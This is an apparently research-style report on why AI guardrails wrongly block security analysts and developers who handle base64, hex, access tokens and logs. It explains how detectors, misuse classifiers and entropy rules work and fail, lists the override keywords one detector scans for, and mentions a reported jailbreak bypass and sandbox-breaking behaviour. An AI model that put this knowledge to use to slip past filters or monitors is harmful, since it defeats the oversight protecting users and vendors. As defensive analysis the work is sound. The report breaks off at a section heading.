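# False positives of AI security guardrails among technical users who handle encoded data

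## Guardrails, encoded data and what counts as a false positive

A guardrail is a mechanism, around an AI model or inside it, that blocks, reroutes or refuses requests it classifies as unsafe. AI companies install guardrails to keep people from using their models for cyberattacks or weapons work, and to keep outsiders from hijacking a model through instructions hidden in a web page or file. A false positive occurs when a guardrail stops legitimate work. Software developers, system administrators and security analysts have more reason than most to expect false positives, because they routinely handle encoded strings, access tokens, server logs and samples of malicious code, which resemble the material used in attacks.

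Suppose an analyst on the night shift of a company's security team gets an alert about one line in a server log:

`02:14:07 host=web-03 user=svc_monitor job=nightly-check arg=d2hvYW1p`

She does not recognize the last eight characters, so she pastes the line into an AI assistant and asks what the job did. Those characters are the word `whoami` encoded in base64, a command that prints the name of the account running it. Monitoring scripts run it to confirm that they have the right permissions. Intruders also run it, often within minutes of breaking into a machine. One sentence would answer her question correctly, but whether she gets it depends partly on guardrails that have to distinguish her from an intruder.

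### Encoded data

Base64 represents any data using 64 printable characters: A–Z, a–z, 0–9, + and /. A computer stores each letter of `whoami` as a byte, which is eight bits. Base64 takes three bytes at a time and splits their 24 bits into four groups of six. The letters `who` have the byte values 119, 104 and 111, or 01110111 01101000 01101111 in binary. Split into sixes, these bits become 011101 110110 100001 101111, or 29, 54, 33 and 47. Base64 numbers its characters from A as 0, so these values correspond to d, 2, h and v. The letters `ami` become `YW1p` in the same way, so `whoami` is encoded as `d2hvYW1p`. If the number of bytes is not a multiple of three, one or two equals signs are added at the end.

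Hexadecimal, or hex, is a simpler encoding that writes each byte as two characters from 0–9 and a–f, so `whoami` becomes `77686f616d69`. It doubles the length of the data, while base64 adds about a third. Programmers use hex to display the raw contents of files and to write file fingerprints, the long strings analysts use to look up known malware.

An access token is a string that a program presents to a service, like a temporary key, to prove it is allowed in. One common type, the JSON Web Token, has three parts written in a variant of base64 and separated by dots. It usually begins with `eyJ`, which is how base64 encodes an opening brace and a quotation mark, and ends with a signature that is unreadable even after decoding. A log is a time-stamped record of what programs did and what visitors sent them, so a web server's log contains attackers' requests word for word, including the ones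 that failed. Malware samples, which are copies of malicious programs kept for study, reach a language model as text, in the form of a hex dump, reconstructed source code, or a script with a long encoded block in the middle.

Ordinary software encodes data because many of its channels were built for text. Web addresses, command lines and JSON (a text format in which programs exchange records) all give special meanings to certain characters, so a stray quotation mark can break a message. Encoding a picture or a password in base64 lets it pass through these channels intact. Attackers encode data for the same reason, and also to hide it. For example, searching a log for the word `whoami` won't find it if it has been encoded. Base64 hides little, though, because it has no key and anyone can decode it in a second. Since ordinary software and attackers both encode data, an encoded string is weak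 evidence of anything until somebody decodes it.

### The guardrails a request may meet

The analyst's question can run into four kinds of guardrail, which take different inputs and leave different traces on her screen.

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input to override the instructions of the user or developer. A prompt-injection detector is a separate program or small model that screens text before the main model reads it. OpenAI's September 2025 system card for the coding model GPT-5-Codex lists websites, documentation and search results as possible sources of such text, and leaked code, a planted backdoor and deleted files among the possible results. The detector screens the user's message or, more often, tool output, which is the data that a program or service returns to an AI agent, such as a log or a JSON record. When an analyst submits a log, the detector estimates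 whether it carries somebody else's instructions and does not assess her intentions. Depending on how the developer set up the detector, her message may be rejected, the attachment may be removed, or an agent may stop halfway through a job without explanation.

A misuse classifier is a separate model that judges whether a request, or the main model's output, helps with a harmful activity. The most detailed public account concerns Anthropic, which sells the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable and, with looser guardrails, to vetted users as Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a two-stage check for cyber misuse. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and escalates whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A trained language model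 then examines the escalated conversations, and the results of both stages determine whether an exchange is blocked. Anthropic trained this classifier on harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testers, with extra weight on long agent tasks.

When the classifier fires, a developer receives a normal response instead of an error. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response includes the stop reason "refusal", a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. It can arrive before any output or in the middle of an answer, and Anthropic acknowledges that benign cybersecurity work can trigger it. Most interfaces then send the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, in a process called fallback. Anthropic can also intervene less visibly. In an article on how it builds its safeguards, it described adding instructions to the model's system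 prompt when a classifier suspects that a user wants spam or malware. A user who is wrongly suspected might notice only that the answer is unusually guarded.

Trained refusals need no second program because the vendor trains the main model itself to decline certain requests. The user sees the refusal as an ordinary reply. For codex-1, an earlier coding model, OpenAI wrote a detailed policy on malware and built synthetic training data around it, but cautioned that such measures could interfere with legitimate work like low-level kernel engineering. Because the refusing model processes the whole conversation, a sentence of context from the analyst may change the result. She may have trouble telling which guardrail she has hit. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) reports that developers receive the same stop reason for classifier blocks and the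 model's own refusals, but that a named category indicates a classifier block.

Account-level enforcement depends on a user's record over time. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access to a model once suspicious activity passes set thresholds, and requests then fail with the error code "cyber_policy". A business that does not give each of its users a separate identifier can lose access for all of them. As a milder measure, OpenAI may slow an account down. According to its help page for GPT-5.6, a high volume of recent requests that look risky can trigger extra checks on every request to two of the models, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. The user sees a notice about additional safety checks and then either the answer or the words "This content can't be shown". According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and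 cybersecurity requests*, a notice does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation. Under the harshest measure, described in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a high-confidence violation causes all future GPT-5 requests from that user's identifier to fail with an "identifier blocked" error, and OpenAI cannot currently lift the block. An analyst who submits encoded commands all night may therefore run into trouble with a request because of the earlier ones.

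### Counting the errors

A filter that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Filter lets it pass | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

These counts give four measures. The last column shows their values for a hypothetical filter that handles 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. The filter flags 18 of the harmful requests and 49 of the 980 harmless ones.

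| Measure | In words | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of harmless items that the filter flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 49/980 = 5% |
| Recall | share of harmful items that the filter flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 18/20 = 90% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are in fact harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 18/67 ≈ 27% |
| Base rate | share of all items that are harmful | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 20/1,000 = 2% |

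People often confuse FPR with precision, and the difference between them explains much of the misunderstanding between vendors and users. The vendor in the example can truthfully report that the filter blocks 5% of harmless requests. A user who reviews the blocked requests can also truthfully complain that most blocks are wrong, since 49 of the 67 (73%) were harmless.

An FPR also depends on the unit counted. If a guardrail flags one request in a harmless agent job of forty requests, and that ends the job, the FPR is 2.5% by request and 100% by task. The FPR also depends on how a vendor combines guardrails. If any one of them can stop a request, the combined FPR is at least as high as that of the layer with the highest FPR. A cascade like Anthropic's lowers the FPR, because the second model can misclassify a harmless request only if the probe has already flagged it.

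Most classifiers compute a score *s* for how likely an item is to be harmful, and the operator chooses a threshold *t*. The filter flags everything with *s* ≥ *t*. Lowering *t* can only add flags, so recall and the FPR each rise or stay the same.

### "Harmless" according to whom

Both columns of the first table apply only once someone has sorted the requests into harmful and harmless. That is easy for a recipe or a bomb threat, but security work is largely dual use, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders, so how to sort it is a matter of policy. Anthropic published its four categories for Fable 5 in an update that Mitchell (2026) covered on 4 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

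| Category | Some of the uses listed | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware; evading antivirus software; developing, modifying or debugging malware | block everything |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission); developing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models miss | block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
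| Low-risk dual use | scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find; testing encryption protocols | allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | debugging; log analysis; incident response; malware reverse engineering (taking a sample apart to learn what it does) | allow; Anthropic regards any block as a probable false positive |

These categories are closer than they look in the table. Debugging malware is prohibited and reverse engineering it is benign, yet analysts routinely reverse engineer a sample by running it in a debugger. Obfuscation, which means scrambling code so that others cannot read it, is also prohibited, but undoing an attacker's obfuscation is a normal part of reverse engineering. Prohibited and benign requests share nearly all their vocabulary and contain the same encoded blocks.

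Whether a block is a false positive also depends on the model and the policy at the time. In July, Anthropic intended to block people searching a program's source code for deep flaws. In September, with Fable 5.1, it decided to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code at every access level, so the same block would now be a mistake. It continued to block such searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships, because attackers are the more common users of that technique, though it acknowledged that some people have innocent reasons to use it. An earlier Anthropic help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, listed only prohibited and high-risk dual use as blocked on those models. By that page, a block on scanning a public server is an error, whereas on Fable 5 it may be deliberate.

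### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk and even benign requests to maintain what it calls a safety margin. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that it knows are probably benign, so that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. In terms of scores, this amounts to a low *t*. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected that to frustrate users. It justified the margin as a way to offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

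The argument for a margin is that classifiers miss some harmful content and people work hard to make them miss more. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a safeguard, often shifts the boundary only a little. If the boundary is set so that it also blocks a band of harmless content, a small shift exposes harmless material. Anthropic cites a June 2026 case in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work of the sort the margin covers.

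The same episode also supports the argument against the margin. Every other model that Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, so in this case the margin blocked something an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says this classifier also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and defenders have to deal with those false positives. Whether they gained anything in return depends on how many future bypasses would have gone beyond harmless material if the margin had been narrower, and one shallow bypass is little evidence for estimating that.

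Malware analysis shows how hard it can be to tell where the margin lies. The July list of benign uses includes malware reverse engineering, alongside log analysis. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for its scheme to give vetted professionals looser guardrails, warned that malware analysis "may be interrupted by our safety classifiers". A later version under the same title includes malware analysis in the work covered by the scheme's lowest tier, and warns that even approved users may have permitted work blocked. Both versions leave triage of security alerts open to everyone. Perhaps the policy changed between July and October, as Anthropic had said it might. Or "malware analysis" may include more than reverse engineering, such as altering a sample to see how it behaves. Most likely, Anthropic still wants to allow most of this work, but its classifiers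 cannot reliably distinguish it from malware development. In any case, an analyst who relied on the July list alone would have expected fewer interruptions than the October page warned of.

### Three ways to be wrongly blocked

"The guardrail wrongly blocked me" can describe three different situations, and each calls for a different remedy.

If a classifier blocks the night-shift analyst's question about `d2hvYW1p`, the block is most likely simply a classifier error. Anthropic lists log analysis as benign, and her request doesn't involve exploitation. Better training data would help her without reducing anyone's protection.

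Suppose a network engineer asks Fable 5 to list the services exposed on his company's public servers. Anthropic classes that task as low-risk dual use, a category in which it deliberately blocks a large fraction of requests, so the classifier may be working as intended if it blocks him. To block fewer requests like his, Anthropic would have to narrow its safety margin and catch fewer harmful requests, or build a classifier accurate enough to need less margin.

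A penetration tester with a signed contract asks for a working exploit and is blocked. Her work is legitimate, but Anthropic intended the block because the classifier cannot check the contract. She disagrees with the policy, so a more accurate classifier would not resolve her complaint, though a verification program might. Anthropic has said that many users complain its safeguards are too broad, and that complaint covers both users like her and users blocked by mistake.

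Even one company's documents can use the term "false positive" inconsistently for these situations. In June, Anthropic applied it to blocks inside the safety margin. In September, it defined false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Read strictly, that definition excludes margin blocks, because Anthropic sets the classifier to make them. The rest of this report uses the broader meaning, which suits the people who get blocked. It counts any block, reroute or refusal of legitimate work as a false positive and notes where the vendor intended it.

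All three can produce the same "cyber" refusal, so they look alike to the user. A user can identify a disagreement with the policy by reading the published policy. Telling an error from a margin block is harder, because an error scores far above the threshold and a margin block just over it, and the refusal does not include the score. Total block counts don't separate the causes either. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, so much of the drop probably came from fewer errors, a narrower margin or both, but the total does not show how much came from each.

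## How filters read base64, hex, tokens and structured text

Suppose the monitoring job in the night-shift analyst's log ran a second command two seconds after the first:

`02:14:09 host=web-03 user=svc_monitor job=nightly-check arg=Y2F0IC9ldGMvc3lzdGVtLXJlbGVhc2U=`

The argument decodes to `cat /etc/system-release`, a harmless command that prints the name and version of the operating system on some Linux servers. Intruders often run a similar command, `cat /etc/passwd`, to list a machine's user accounts. The two commands share their first twelve characters in base64, so a filter that judges encoded text by its appearance has little basis for distinguishing them.

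### Rules that flag the encoding itself

The crudest rule matches the shape of an encoding without checking the contents. For base64, it might match any run of 24 or more characters from the base64 alphabet. That catches the analyst's second argument, along with most pictures, certificates and email attachments stored as text. It also catches text that isn't base64, such as a 64-character file fingerprint in hex or a long file path made of letters and slashes, because the base64 alphabet includes all of those characters.

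Security teams had this problem before language models. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how detection rules accumulate exceptions, reproduces a monitoring rule that fires when someone encodes a file in base64 with the Windows program certutil. The rule's notes include a warning that legitimate use "will trigger some false positives". An analyst normally reviews such an alert and can dismiss it, but a user blocked by a guardrail on the same evidence has no analyst to appeal to.

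Some AI guardrails can be set to block any encoded text. AWS News Feed's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) summarizes a post by Kethamakka on Amazon's security blog, which proposes "zero-tolerance encoding detection" as the last of three layers. The operator sets it up as a denied topic, a subject the guardrail blocks outright. That is reasonable for a shop's chatbot, since customers have no need to send hex, but in a coding assistant it would regularly block ordinary work.

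A rule can also target requests for encoded output. Microsoft lists these among the attacks that its Prompt Shields filter detects, and gives the example of a user who wants to talk only in URL encoding, which writes a space as `%20`. Web developers often need URL-encoded strings. The user in Microsoft's example wants the whole conversation encoded, so a request for one encoded string may well pass, but Microsoft doesn't distinguish the two cases in its documentation.

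### Decoding first, then searching for keywords

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, publishes its rules in unusual detail. As of July 2026, its *Prompt Injection Detection* described a detector that decoded base64 and hex and searched the result for six keywords: "ignore", "bypass", "override", "reveal", "system" and "prompt".

An operator might worry that random data will sometimes spell a keyword by accident, since encryption keys, signatures and compressed files all decode to bytes that look random. Take *n* random bytes and one six-letter keyword, ignoring case. A byte has 256 possible values, and two of them match a given letter (the capital and the small one), so the chance of matching one letter is 2/256, or 2⁻⁷. Six letters in a row match with a chance of 2⁻⁴². The keyword can start at almost any of the *n* positions, so

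P ≈ *n* × 2⁻⁴²

Five of OpenRouter's keywords have six letters, and the eight-letter "override" adds almost nothing to the chance of a match, so the chance for the whole list is about five times that for a single six-letter keyword. For a megabyte of random bytes, that is about one in 880,000. The same megabyte would have a 38% chance of containing any given three-letter word.

Accidental matches are therefore negligible, and the false positives come from data that really contains the keywords. The analyst's second argument, for example, contains "system". The same command would pass in plain text, because OpenRouter's plain-text patterns require either a phrase, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, or "system" in a suspicious position, such as "system override". In decoded text, a single keyword is enough for a match.

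Rules that search decoded text for words such as "system" and "prompt" can match ordinary configuration files. Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers, issues access tokens whose middle part names the program's account, starting with `system:serviceaccount:`. A rule that decodes this part will find "system" in every token. Developers who build AI products also store their instructions to the model in encoded settings, which are likely to contain both words. Malware strings often contain Windows folder names such as `System32`, which match if the rule accepts parts of words.

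Quoted attacks are harder to handle. If an analyst submits a phishing email that contains a hidden instruction to an AI system, the detector correctly identifies the instruction but still stops legitimate work. OpenRouter gives a prompt about security testing as an example of a possible false positive. In block mode, OpenRouter rejects the request. In redact mode, it replaces the whole segment containing an encoded keyword and forwards the rest, so the model may be asked to explain a log that is missing its most important line.

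Adding decoders lets a filter check more kinds of encoded text, but it also creates more chances of a false positive. A research system described in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) decodes seven encodings, then checks four versions of each input against 93 patterns. One version is in lower case, and another has repeated characters removed.

### Entropy thresholds

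Some filters treat unpredictable text as suspicious. They measure it with Shannon entropy, which is high when a string uses many different characters about equally often. If *pᵢ* is the share of the string's characters that are symbol *i*, its entropy in bits per character is

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

The sentence "the nightly check ran without errors" has 36 characters, including five spaces. The spaces contribute (5/36) × log₂(36/5), or about 0.40 bits, to its Shannon entropy per character, and all 17 distinct symbols together give 3.83 bits. In base64, the same sentence uses 27 distinct symbols and has 4.58 bits per character, although its meaning hasn't changed.

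| String | Length | Entropy | Above 3.5? | Above 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the English sentence | 36 | 3.83 | yes | no |
| the same sentence in base64 | 48 | 4.58 | yes | yes |
| `Y2F0IC9ldGMvc3lzdGVtLXJlbGVhc2U=` | 32 | 4.45 | yes | no |
| `d2hvYW1p` (`whoami` in base64) | 8 | 3.00 | no | no |
| `77686f616d69` (`whoami` in hex) | 12 | 2.45 | no | no |

The two thresholds are defaults of secret scanners, programs that search code and web traffic for leaked passwords and keys. Guardrails that keep credentials out of prompts search for the same things. *SecretSifter* (2026) uses a threshold of 3.5, which ordinary English exceeds. The widely used scanner detect-secrets defaults to 4.5 for base64 and 3.0 for hex, according to Classifyre.

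The scanner needs two entropy thresholds because a string's maximum entropy depends on its length and on how many different symbols it can contain. A string of *n* characters can't exceed log₂ *n* bits per character, so nothing shorter than 23 characters reaches 4.5. Hex has only 16 symbols and can't exceed 4 bits at any length. The documentation of another scanner, KeyHog, lists typical hex fingerprints at 3.5 to 4.0, so a threshold of 3.0 flags nearly all of them. Entropy is also unreliable for short strings. *Measuring Privacy Leakage for IDS Rules* (2013) found that distinguishing random data in base64 from plain text by entropy takes at least 100 bytes, and most tokens and command arguments in a log are shorter than that or not much longer.

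In practice, these thresholds mostly flag harmless strings in ordinary software. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) lists file names that contain a hash, resources stored in base64 and scrambled library code. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) ran secret scanners over 292,527 lines from four open-source projects. One scanner reported ten secrets, all false positives. Its entropy rule had flagged a constant that lists the characters allowed in web addresses, which scores high because no character repeats.

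Scanners reduce false positives by checking context. GitGuardian accepts an entropy as low as 3 but also requires a name such as "secret" or "token" next to the value. This helps with scrambled code, but less with test files and login records, where fields with such names hold dummy values or expired tokens.

Malware analysis tools apply the same method to whole programs, measuring entropy per byte, with a maximum of 8 bits. In figures cited by *Wavelet decomposition of software entropy reveals symptoms of malicious code* (2016), ordinary programs averaged 5.09 bits and packed ones, which carry their code in compressed form, averaged 6.80. Tools set the cutoff for "packed" between 6.5 and 7.4, and *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) concludes that the choice rests largely on researchers' subjective experience. These cutoffs don't work for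 a base64 sample pasted into a chat, because base64's 64 symbols (plus padding) limit it to about 6 bits per character.

Relaxing an entropy rule to help one group of users can leave another group's false positives in place. *My LLM Security System Thought Academic Papers Were Hacker Attacks*, by a developer named Singh, describes a detector for machine-generated gibberish that flagged 54 of 75 academic, legal and financial texts. After Singh relaxed the entropy test for text that is at least 65% letters, the detector flagged only five. The test was small, and Singh measured the fix on the same documents that had prompted it. The new rule would also treat most base64 as prose, since 52 of its 64 symbols are letters, but it would still apply the full test to random hex, which is about 38% letters.

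### Classifiers that react to form

A learned classifier splits text into short pieces called tokens (unrelated to access tokens) and computes its score from them without decoding anything. It processes a base64 string as a series of odd fragments, and the score depends on where similar fragments appeared in the training data. If they appeared mainly in attacks, the classifier will have learned to treat encoded text as an attack.

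Filters can flag structured text even when none of it is encoded. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a banking tool that returned a record with a single field, `message`, containing "Password updated." PIGuard, a popular prompt-injection detector, gave it a score of 1.00, the highest possible. Liu argues that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs, and shows that field names, markup and source labels can by themselves change the false positive rate. Logs and JSON records may therefore trigger false positives because of their format, regardless of any encoded data in them.

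Longer texts are more likely to cause false positives. Some detectors process 512 tokens at a time, so Liu split longer texts into segments and kept the highest score, following the instructions for Meta's Prompt Guard models. If each harmless segment had a 1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a log of twenty segments would have an 18% chance of being flagged. Encoded data usually breaks into more tokens per character than English does, so it fills more segments.

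Published scores on ordinary prompts are weak evidence of how filters handle encoded data. Mozilla.ai's reference page *Prompt Guard 2* reports a false positive rate of about 3.2% on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks but are written as sentences rather than server logs. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared guardrails on several AI platforms and found that code-review prompts were among the harmless prompts they commonly misclassified, which fits Liu's explanation.

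The obvious remedy is to train classifiers on data in which encoding doesn't predict the label. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs each risky example with a harmless one of the same form, such as a request to decode and execute a hidden instruction with a request to decode and display "Hello World". With enough such pairs, a classifier would have to rely on what the user wants done with the string. However, the strings in this example are short phrases, and what a classifier learns from them may not carry over to a night's worth of logs.

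### A language model as judge

An operator can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge the text. Liu gave two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the start of the answer.

This should suit the analyst, since the judge receives her question as well as the log. But at the default threshold, Liu's judges flagged 4.4% and 5.4% of harmless tool outputs in a customer service simulation, and the operator has to run a fairly large model on every output. A judge that must answer immediately can't write out the decoded text first. Letting it reason before answering would make that possible, but it would be slower and might decode a long string incorrectly. A log that quotes an attack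 remains a likely false positive, because the correct answer to Liu's question may be "Yes" even though the analyst only wants the attack explained. Liu used only one wording of the question, so we don't know how much a better one would help.

### What the cloud providers document

The large cloud providers treat encoded input quite differently. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists as a limitation that the filter "doesn't decode or inspect encoded content", including base64, hex and URL encoding. The same page has the fullest advice on false positives and rates their risk at each sensitivity level, from "very low" to "high". Its advice on prompt injection is not quite consistent, because it calls the most sensitive level potentially suitable but recommends starting at a medium or high confidence threshold. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* record a January 2026 upgrade to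 the injection filter in two Asian regions to reduce false positives, but give no figure for the reduction.

Microsoft classifies encoding as a type of attack but also uses it as a defense. An optional feature called Spotlighting converts outside documents to base64 before the main model processes them, so that the model treats them as less trustworthy. This occasionally makes the model mention base64 unprompted in its answers. A rule against base64 would flag every document if it ran after the conversion. For false positives, Microsoft suggests logging instead of blocking, checking which attack types are being detected, and exempting trusted sources.

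AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the filter can flag the developer's own instructions as an attack, but it doesn't mention encoded input. It tells developers to tag the user's text so that the filter checks only that text. None of these pages gives a false positive rate for encoded data, so operators have to measure it themselves.

### Choosing how to handle encoded data

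Filters that ignored encoded text would produce far fewer of these false positives, but a capable model can often read base64 without help, so it may understand an instruction that the filter skipped. It is less clear how common such attacks are. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* reports that Cisco's security researchers found no sophisticated encoding in prompt logs recovered from real attackers. This is a reason to give little weight to the presence of encoding alone. It is weaker evidence about instructions planted in documents, since the logs recorded what attackers typed themselves.

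Decoding and then scanning takes the least computation of any way to judge the content. It also gives the user a reason she can check, because the filter can show her the decoded word. Its weakness is the keyword list. Applying the same phrase patterns to decoded text as to plain text would let `cat /etc/system-release` through, but it would miss hostile instructions that use a keyword in an unlisted phrase, and it would still flag quoted attacks.

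Labeling the source of each piece of text helps a filter judge instructions, because an order to the assistant is normal in a user's message but odd in a log. Microsoft (2025) describes markers that show the model where untrusted text begins and ends. Labels work best in agents, where the software can track which tool returned each piece of text. They fail when an analyst pastes a log into the chat, because her question and the attacker's text then arrive in the same message.

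Operators can also scan only untrusted fields. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* describes how to select parts of the input and leave the rest unprocessed. In a web server's log, visitors supply the requested address and browser name, while the server supplies the time and its own name, so only the visitors' fields need scanning. Choosing the wrong fields can leave attacks undetected. OpenRouter scans all messages by default but can restrict the scan to the user's messages. This prevents false positives on logs that an agent fetches, but it also leaves any instructions planted in those logs unchecked. On AWS calls that depend on tags, the filter doesn't check for prompt attacks at all if the developer forgets to add them.

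All four providers can record a match without blocking anything, so an operator can count false positives on real traffic before anyone loses work. OpenRouter and Google both recommend starting this way, though it offers no protection in the meantime. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security layer for AI agents, instead holds commands that look obfuscated until the user approves them. These include some that combine base64 with an instruction to pass the result to another program, which deployment scripts do legitimately. A developer at the keyboard can approve a command in a moment, but an agent working overnight will wait until morning, and a user who approves thirty harmless commands a day may stop reading them.

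For a product with many technical users, the best starting point is probably to decode the common encodings, scan only text that outsiders can write, match phrases instead of single words, and log matches for a few weeks before blocking any. A public chatbot that never needs encoded input can use a cruder rule.

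## Testing a prompt-injection detector on harmless technical data

PIGuard, the detector that gave a harmless password confirmation the highest possible score, flags 0.2% of the harmless items in one published test and 29.5% in another. The first test uses emails, tables and answers to coding questions, which resemble PIGuard's training data. The second uses records that tools return to an AI agent. A false positive rate is therefore of little use to an operator who doesn't know what kind of text was tested. Few published tests include harmless base64 or hex, so an operator whose users handle encoded data will probably have to run their own test.

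### Trigger words and over-defense

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) gave the problem its usual name, over-defense. An over-defensive detector flags a harmless sentence because it contains a word that is common in attacks, such as "ignore". Li and Liu compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts, kept the words that were much more common in attacks, and had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. Detector developers often report results on this set, NotInject.

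Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the NotInject sentences, and ProtectAI v2, a popular open detector, flagged 43%. Li and Liu then trained their own detector, first called InjecGuard and later PIGuard, which flagged 13%. To reduce false positives, they tested an early version on each token in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless samples using those tokens, and retrained the detector from scratch with those samples added to the training data.

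Attacks in formats such as base64, JSON, log files and configuration files were rare in the detector's training data, so Li and Liu added 435 generated attacks in 17 such formats. Before they applied their correction, this raised the share of NotInject sentences flagged from 25% to 36%. NotInject contains no encoded data, so this result doesn't show whether the detector also flagged more harmless base64. But all the added samples were attacks, so training on them may have made the detector more likely to flag the formats themselves.

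### Replaying an agent's tool outputs

NotInject's sentences read like chat messages, whereas a detector inside an agent screens records, lists and confirmations returned by tools. Liu built a test from such tool outputs, using two agent benchmarks that supply the correct sequence of tool calls for every task. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu ran the correct calls in the benchmarks' simulated environments, without an attacker or a language model, and saved the outputs. Because the data contained no planted injections, every output was harmless and needed no human label.

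The test used 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 outputs from 675 τ-bench tasks. AgentDojo returns its records in YAML, a text format that lists names and values, and τ-bench returns JSON. Liu ran fifteen detectors at their default thresholds and counted a task as stopped if a detector flagged any of its outputs, since the agent would then lose data it needed or have to wait for a human. For comparison, Liu also ran the detectors on about 7,500 passages of ordinary text from software documentation, business emails and educational web pages.

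| Detector | Ordinary text: FPR | AgentDojo: FPR per output | AgentDojo: tasks stopped | τ-bench: FPR per output | τ-bench: tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 1.6% | 12.1% | 34.0% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
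| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.3% | 3.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| TestSavant-L | 3.8% | 3.2% | 10.3% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Sentinel v2 | 17.2% | 2.1% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
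| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The flagged outputs contain no instructions. A typical one is "Password updated.", from a task in which the user had asked the agent to change a password and pay a bill. If a detector drops that confirmation, the task fails even though there was no attack.

An AgentDojo task has 3.5 outputs on average, so if flags fell at random, a detector that flagged 30% of outputs would stop about 71% of tasks. ProtectAI v2 stops close to that share. PIGuard flags nearly the same share of outputs as ProtectAI v2 but stops about 60% of tasks, because its flags cluster more in the same tasks. An operator should therefore count stopped tasks directly instead of estimating them from the rate per output.

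Detectors' false-positive rates on ordinary text poorly predicted their rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flags 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but two-thirds of τ-bench's tool outputs. Qualifire Sentinel flags 18% of ordinary text and less than 1% of tool outputs. A team that tested only on ordinary text would choose ProtectAI v2 over Qualifire Sentinel and get far more false positives on tool outputs.

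The detectors' false positive rankings on the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, match each other much more closely, with a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.67. A value of 1 means two rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. The rates themselves can still differ a lot. Prismor's is 6.5% on one benchmark and 46.2% on the other, so even a test on another company's agent may miss a problem that would appear on one's own data.

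### Field names and source labels

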